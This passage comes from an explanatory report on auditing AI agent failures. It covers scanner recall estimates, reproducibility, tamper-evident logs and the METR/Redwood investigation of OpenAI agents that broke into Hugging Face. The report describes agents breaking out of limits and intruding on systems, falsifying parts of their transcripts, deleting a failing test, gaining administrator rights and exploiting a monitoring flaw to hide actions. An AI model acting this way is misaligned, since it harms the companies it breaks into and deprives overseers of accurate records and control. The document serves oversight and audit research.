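Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose there are 48 more failures that neither scanner can recognise, perhaps because both read only the agent's messages and these failures appear only in tool output. The true total is then 248, but the estimate remains 200 because n₁, n₂ and m include none of the 48. The estimate therefore implies that the scanners missed 20 failures, when they missed 68.

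The error also arises when some failures are just harder for both scanners, without being invisible. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the probabilities that A and B find failure i, and let ā and b̄ be their averages over all N failures. The expected overlap is the sum of aᵢ × bᵢ, which equals N × (ā × b̄ + cov(a, b)). The covariance, cov(a, b), is positive when failures that are easy for A tend to be easy for B. Substituting the expected values into the formula gives approximately

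N̂ ≈ N × ā × b̄ / (ā × b̄ + cov(a, b)).

The estimate is correct when the covariance is zero and too low when it is positive. In the extreme case, the two scanners are copies of the same model and flag the same 150 failures. The formula then gives 150 × 150 / 150 = 150, so recall appears perfect however many failures both missed.

The estimate can also be too high. If A specialises in refusals and B in tool errors, they will rarely flag the same run, and the small overlap inflates the estimated total. For similar checkers, such as two language models with the same instructions, a positive covariance seems much more likely, so their estimate is best treated as a rough minimum.

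An audit can reveal a shared blind spot if the human auditor doesn't have it too. In the example, A missed an estimated 98 failures according to the audit and 50 according to the comparison with B. But 50 is within the audit's interval of 32 to 227, so the reviewer would have to read more runs to establish whether the two methods disagree.

Of the three methods, a random audit makes the fewest assumptions and is probably the best choice when failures are fairly common. When failures are as rare as Anthropic's break-ins, only planting failures can produce enough cases to measure, but the results depend heavily on how realistic the plants are. Two checkers are most informative when they use different evidence, for example when one reads the transcript and the other tests the database.

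### More reviewers with the same premises

Language models make it easy to add more reviewers. But Krentsel and colleagues argue that if all the reviewers work from the same requirements, tests and context, their agreement is not new evidence that these premises are right.

Krentsel and colleagues accept that extra reviewers using different agents or tools can catch ordinary defects, suspicious optimisations and references to software that does not exist. Their argument concerns failures that the shared premises hide. For example, suppose that 20% of failures are invisible to anyone who accepts the premises, and that each reviewer independently finds 60% of the rest. Together, k reviewers find a share of

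0.8 × (1 − 0.4ᵏ).

One reviewer finds 48% of the failures, two find 67%, three find 75% and ten find just under 80%. A second reviewer is well worth adding, but the gains shrink until the tenth adds almost nothing. Using the Lincoln–Petersen formula to estimate the total number of failures from the overlap between any two reviewers' findings would give a figure 20% too low.

CAISI's experience supports the argument. Combining several models reduced the effect of any one model's occasional errors. But the models often flagged legitimate solutions as unintended, and their reliability "improved significantly" when the team told them what the intended solution was. The models also struggled to tell from the transcript whether an agent had passed, so the team gave them the score. CAISI does not publish figures for these improvements, so readers cannot tell how much the extra information helped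 compared with using several models.

The CVE-Bench instructions were an example of a flawed premise. They had not told agents to exploit the specified vulnerability, so someone who read only the instructions and the grader's criterion could reasonably have accepted a crashed server as a success. CAISI later added a rule that such an attempt fails. Its reviewer models could flag these cases before then because people who knew the purpose of the task had written the models' rubric. Improving the premises by putting clearer rules in the prompts also reduced false alarms.

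A test of BenchGuard, an automated tool for auditing benchmarks, provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Mohl and colleagues report that its recall with one model rose from 83.3% to 91.7% on a scientific benchmark when it received full transcripts. Those percentages would fit 10 and 11 flaws out of 12, so the improvement may be a single flaw. On another benchmark, for which the tool had only summaries of the transcripts, the effect was inconsistent.

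Other findings show the limits of the argument. The leaked examples in the tau-bench agent and B4's refusals were in the logs from the start. Evaluators already knew that a test must not contain its own answers and that refusing a task is different from being unable to do it. They needed someone or something to read the logs, not better requirements. Krentsel and colleagues would probably class these as ordinary defects, which they agree more review can catch. Extra reviewers therefore help less when shared premises hide a larger share of failures. The 20% in the calculation is invented, and the paper's cases cannot provide a real figure.

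Reviewers also know things that nobody has written down. Krentsel and colleagues expect that a human expert would have rejected the database that stored nothing, but they warn that agents cannot be relied on to apply such common sense. A language model might still reject it, since its training data includes a great deal about databases. A direct test would be to give several models the program and its original requirements and count how many reject it.

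When the premise is a factual claim about the environment, a developer can often test it. In Anthropic's security exercises, the prompt described the machines as offline. A simple search for successful connections to public internet addresses could have disproved this without extra reviewers.

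## What makes evidence reproducible and auditable

A search like this is limited by the quality of its logs, which usually belong to the company whose agent is under suspicion. Evidence is auditable if an outside party can test a claim without relying on whoever made it. Publishing a transcript is rarely enough, because there are several ways to check a claim and each needs different material.

### Four ways to check a claim

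Suppose a company reports that its coding agent deleted tests in 31 of 1,000 runs. A sceptic could apply the company's scanner to the same 1,000 transcripts, which should produce 31 flags again. They could also rerun the agent on the same tasks and count how often it deletes tests. To trace the claim, they could open the 31 transcripts and find the command in each that removed the file. They could also ask to choose what to inspect, including runs that the company left out of the 1,000.

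A claim can pass some of these checks and fail others. If the company removed 200 embarrassing transcripts before it ran the scanner, rerunning the analysis still gives 31, and every flag still leads to a real deletion. Only someone who can see records outside the 1,000 transcripts will notice the removal. Rerunning the agent shows what it does now, under the conditions of the rerun, so checking whether it deleted a particular customer's files last March requires the record from March.

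### Why a rerun may give a different result

A language model usually draws each token at random from a list of likely ones, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Even if developers make the model always pick the most likely token, its output can vary because servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change how the hardware rounds numbers. These rounding differences occasionally change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Results can also differ because a website has new content, a tool times out, or the company has updated the model without changing its name.

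Small differences matter because each step depends on the ones before it. If each of 50 steps has a 1% chance of departing from the original run, the chance that the whole run stays the same is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

A single rerun is therefore weak evidence, and evaluators should report how often they ran the agent, how often it failed, and an uncertainty interval for the failure rate. If an agent fails in a certain way in 2% of attempts, 20 reruns give only a 33% chance of seeing the failure, and it takes about 150 to reach 95%. A company that could not reproduce a problem in 20 attempts therefore has little evidence that the problem is absent.

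Running each task several times also shows differences between agents that average scores don't. Suppose agents A and B both average 95% on 100 tasks. A always passes the same 95 tasks, while B has a 95% chance of passing each task on each attempt. A scores 95 on every run, and B usually scores between 91 and 99. If both try every task five times, A passes 95 tasks on all five attempts and B passes only about 77 on all five.

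These 500 attempts cover only 100 tasks, so they are not 500 independent observations. Treating them as independent gives a margin of about two percentage points on either side of 95%, but A's repeated attempts at the same tasks don't show how it would do on new ones. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of the work the agent will face, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%.

### What a usable record contains

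Suppose a vendor claims that "the agent passed 95 of 100 tasks". An outsider needs several kinds of record to check this:

| Record | What the outsider could miss without it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The vendor tested a stronger model than the one it sells |
| Prompts and surrounding program | The prompt contained examples from the test |
| Tool inputs and outputs | The agent looked up the answers online |
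| State of files and databases before and after each run | The agent reported a refund that it never made |
| Grader code, and its output for each task | The grader accepted a crashed server as a successful attack |
| Timestamps | The vendor changed the grader halfway through |
| Exclusions and number of attempts | The vendor dropped failed runs or counted only the best ones |

Exclusions can change the score substantially. If the vendor began with 120 tasks and dropped 20 because "the environment crashed", the true result could be anywhere from 95 out of 120 (79%), if the agent would have failed all 20, to 115 out of 120 (96%), if it would have passed them all. The number of attempts matters just as much. A vendor that counts the best of three independent attempts can report a pass rate of about 95% for an agent that passes 63% of the time on a single attempt.

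With the full record, the outsider can run the grader again on the stored final states and see whether it still accepts 95 of them. They can also choose which passes to check for shortcuts. If the agent cheated in 10 of the 95, a random sample of 20 passes has a 92% chance of including at least one, while 20 passes picked by the vendor might include none.

Investigating an incident requires more evidence than checking a test score, because investigators want to know why the incident happened. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort possible causes into three groups. System factors include training data and the program around the model, contextual factors include the task and the tools, and cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes in understanding or deciding. The paper lists activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools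 as information that could confirm or rule out each cause.

Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history but sometimes gives generic advice because the order database limits how many requests it accepts. An investigator who saw only the agent's replies could easily blame the model. In another of their examples, a coding agent fails to fix a bug because the surrounding program doesn't show it all the error messages. They recommend that developers and the companies that deploy agents keep such information and give it to investigators on request. Public incident databases can't replace these records, since they depend on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning.

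### Hash chains

A complete record is of little use if somebody can quietly rewrite it. A hash function H turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different string, and for a good function nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same string. A hash chain applies the function to each log entry together with the previous hash:

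h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i).

Here e_i is the i-th entry, ‖ joins two texts, and h₀ is a starting value that everyone knows. The agent that deleted a failing test could have left this chain, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones:

| i | Entry e_i | Hash h_i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran the tests: one failure | 3f9a |
| 2 | Deleted the test file | b27c |
| 3 | Ran the tests: no failures | 58e1 |

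Suppose the company later changes entry 2 to "Renamed a variable". The second hash changes, say to 91d4. Since the third hash depends on the second, it changes too, say to 0c6b. An auditor who received 58e1 on the day of the run can recompute the chain, get 0c6b, and conclude that somebody has altered the record.

This works only if the auditor, or someone else the company doesn't control, holds the latest hash. Otherwise the company can alter an entry, recompute everything after it and present a consistent chain. It could also delete entry 3, since a chain ending in b27c looks fine to anyone who has never seen 58e1. The hash protects only the entries that came before it, so a company that sends one every hour has up to an hour to rewrite its newest entries.

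A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when written. If the agent keeps its own log and falsely writes "Deleted nothing", the chain preserves the false entry. It also cannot show that the log is complete, because an unrecorded action leaves no gap in the hashes.

The agent should therefore have no part in making the record. The program that carries out its actions can write the log and send it to a machine the agent cannot reach. Developers have to test this separation, because it can fail. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

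A developer may still be able to alter or delete a log that the agent cannot. One remedy is to register every run with an outside party before it begins, so that a missing transcript is easy to notice. This would also make it harder to leave failed attempts out of a score.

### What METR and Redwood Research could check

In the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was under investigation and also held the records. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July 2026, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

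Under the agreement, the investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs, or examine the agents' earlier activity in training or their later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure.

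#### A fuller dataset changed the findings

The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. On their first visit, they started with about 80 transcripts and later received about 200 more. OpenAI had assembled this set by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the set was.

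On the investigators' second visit, METR tested how complete the set of transcripts was. It took a random sample of messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced 25% of them. It estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

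For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The selection rule was much simpler, requiring only that a transcript mention the message board. With the combined set of about 1,300, the investigators could follow messages from writer to reader and reconstruct the agents' large joint projects. Only then did they also learn that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that their view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times story in The Indian Express).

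OpenAI deserves some credit for repeating a test that exposed the weakness of its own data and then inviting the investigators back. But in early August it had turned down their request for a broader set of data because it would take too long to assemble, and the investigators had agreed to continue with what they had. If the investigation had ended there, the public would have received an account based on less than a third of the activity.

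#### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators repeated the test on the larger set. They drew 100 random messages from the board, leaving out pieces of files, and had an analysis agent search every transcript for the action that had written each one. It found the action for 93. For six more, it found the agent that had probably written the message, directly or through a script, but not the action. It could not place one message at all. (The report's table lists seven cases in the middle group, which brings the total to 101.)

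From this, METR concluded that agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. Some activity was missing from the transcripts because the agents' working environments were prone to resets that erased recent history, and some transcripts ended early. The sample is consistent with both conclusions but too small to confirm them. If 99 of 100 messages can be traced to an agent in the dataset, the 95% confidence interval for the true share starts just below 95%. For the share of messages with a known action, 93 of 100, the interval runs from about 86% to 97%.

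This test can reveal missing transcripts because it compares the transcripts with a second record, the board. If a transcript is missing, the messages its agent posted are still on the board, but no transcript shows an agent writing them. The test would miss an agent that joined the attack without ever using the board, and so would the rule that selected the transcripts. The test also assumes that the board is complete. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the forbidden messages that agents exchanged through the same software. The investigators found this figure plausible but did not examine it carefully.

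#### Falsified entries and missing times

The investigators found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and these were small, obvious tests. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. The copy of the message board is slightly less secure evidence, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

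The transcripts also gave only rough start and end times for each run, with no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent saw the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 of these known times in turn and predicted each from its neighbours. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the real time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off, and errors are probably larger where agents rarely saw the time. The estimates would have been unnecessary if OpenAI had logged a time for each action.

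#### A model that nobody could query

Nobody could rerun most of the agents in the attack, because after the incident OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind about 95% of them. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either. Only GPT-5.6 Sol was still available.

When a developer locks away a model that has broken into another company, investigators can only read what the agents did. They can't test whether the attack still happens if they remove the message board or give the agents solvable tasks. The precaution is understandable, but the developer could contain the model and still allow these tests by keeping it in a sealed environment where a few investigators can query it.

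Readers of the published report cannot rerun the analysis, because the transcripts remain with OpenAI, and they can trace the report's claims only to the excerpts it includes.

#### Redaction, criticism and METR's defence

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

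These terms were better than some METR has accepted. For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before publication. The review that found the flaw in OpenAI's monitoring took place between 21 July and 11 August. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

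Critics objected mainly to the investigation's scope. Fortune (2026) describes commentators who asked why the investigators had only six days and why OpenAI had confined them to the attack on Hugging Face. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation. He told the New York Times that the investigation covered "arguably not even the most important parts". He considers the agents' breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

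METR answers part of the criticism in a footnote, saying that it depends on good working relationships with companies and does not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after an incident. The investigators knew this while drafting and negotiating redactions, and it influenced some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their substantive claims. Elsewhere they praise OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts at a busy time and call the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI's spokesperson also called it a precedent and said the company would use what it had learned to better support later investigations.

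The footnote is candid, but readers cannot tell which judgements it refers to. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR does not accept payment for its assessments, though companies do provide access and free use of their models. Refusing fees removes one source of pressure, but a company can still decide not to invite an evaluator back. The restrictions on scope were probably worse for the public than the redactions, because a reader can allow for a paraphrased quotation but not for events that nobody outside the company has examined.

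### Proposals and pledges for wider access

Shortly before the investigation began, METR published a proposal for how such investigations should work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was of the narrower kind.

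In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as an employee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what evaluators may receive, depending on the evaluation: saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with staff.

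The terms differ between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the company's control over them. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment evaluations. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

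Apollo obtained the clearest rules on publication, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. These rules improve on the summer's monitoring review because readers will at least know where the gaps are.

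Choosing what to inspect remains the weak point. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property, and chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey METR proposed in October. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. Assessors cannot access the company's internal chat, for instance, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than "employee level" access.

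OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the pilots may lead to more. But on the evidence up to the end of November 2026, OpenAI has not kept the September pledge as Altman worded it. Anthropic's agreement with METR on its own hacking incidents seems broader in one respect, because it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU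 safety rules already cover.

Even then, much of what happened in this year's incidents would fall outside the duties, because the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. The six-month minimum for keeping logs can also be too short. Anthropic found its January break-in only in August, when a company that kept logs for the minimum period could already have deleted the transcripts.

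A duty to investigate incidents is also of limited use without a standard for the evidence. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models called for companies to provide a "root cause analysis" of incidents, but that the EU had not explained how to conduct one or what information to base it on.

OpenAI links its new assessments to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants Congress to make companies report incidents and containment failures, and he co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act. Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

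Lawsuits are another way to obtain the records. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. A party to a lawsuit can ask a judge to order the other side to hand over documents that it might not agree to show an invited evaluator, but the court can only obtain records that someone has made and kept.

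### The costs of keeping and sharing records

Storage cost is the weakest reason for not keeping transcripts. If the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched average 10,000 tokens, at about four bytes per token, they would take up about 19 terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping them would cost about $400 a month. Copies of the environment are much larger. Saving ten gigabytes for each of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review would cost about $28,000 a month, though a developer can avoid most of this cost by storing one starting copy and only the files that each run changed.

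Privacy is a better reason for restraint, because an agent that handles customer service or email fills its transcripts with other people's personal details. Deleting a customer's message would break a hash chain built directly from the messages. The developer can instead build the chain from separate hashes, each computed from one entry and a random number, which prevents anyone from guessing a short message from its hash. If a customer asks for deletion, the developer erases the message and the random number but keeps the hash, so an auditor can still verify everything else. Because the auditor can no longer read the deleted message, a company could misuse deletion to hide a failure. Logging who deleted each message, and why, would make that harder.

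Security and trade secrets are mostly reasons to limit publication. Transcripts of an attack can contain working passwords and methods that others could copy, and a model's raw reasoning may help competitors work out how its developer trained it. The Straits Times reports that companies also worry that evaluators will take what they learn to rivals. To address this, evaluators in the summer's monitoring review used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

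These precautions let an outsider read everything but publish only part of it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, told the New York Times that assessors get access to nuclear and aviation systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. The comparison is fair for inspection, although those industries have regulators who can insist on it. Secrecy is a less convincing reason for a company to limit which weeks an investigator may study or which employees may talk, because an investigator who has already agreed to confidentiality can also keep another week of records secret.
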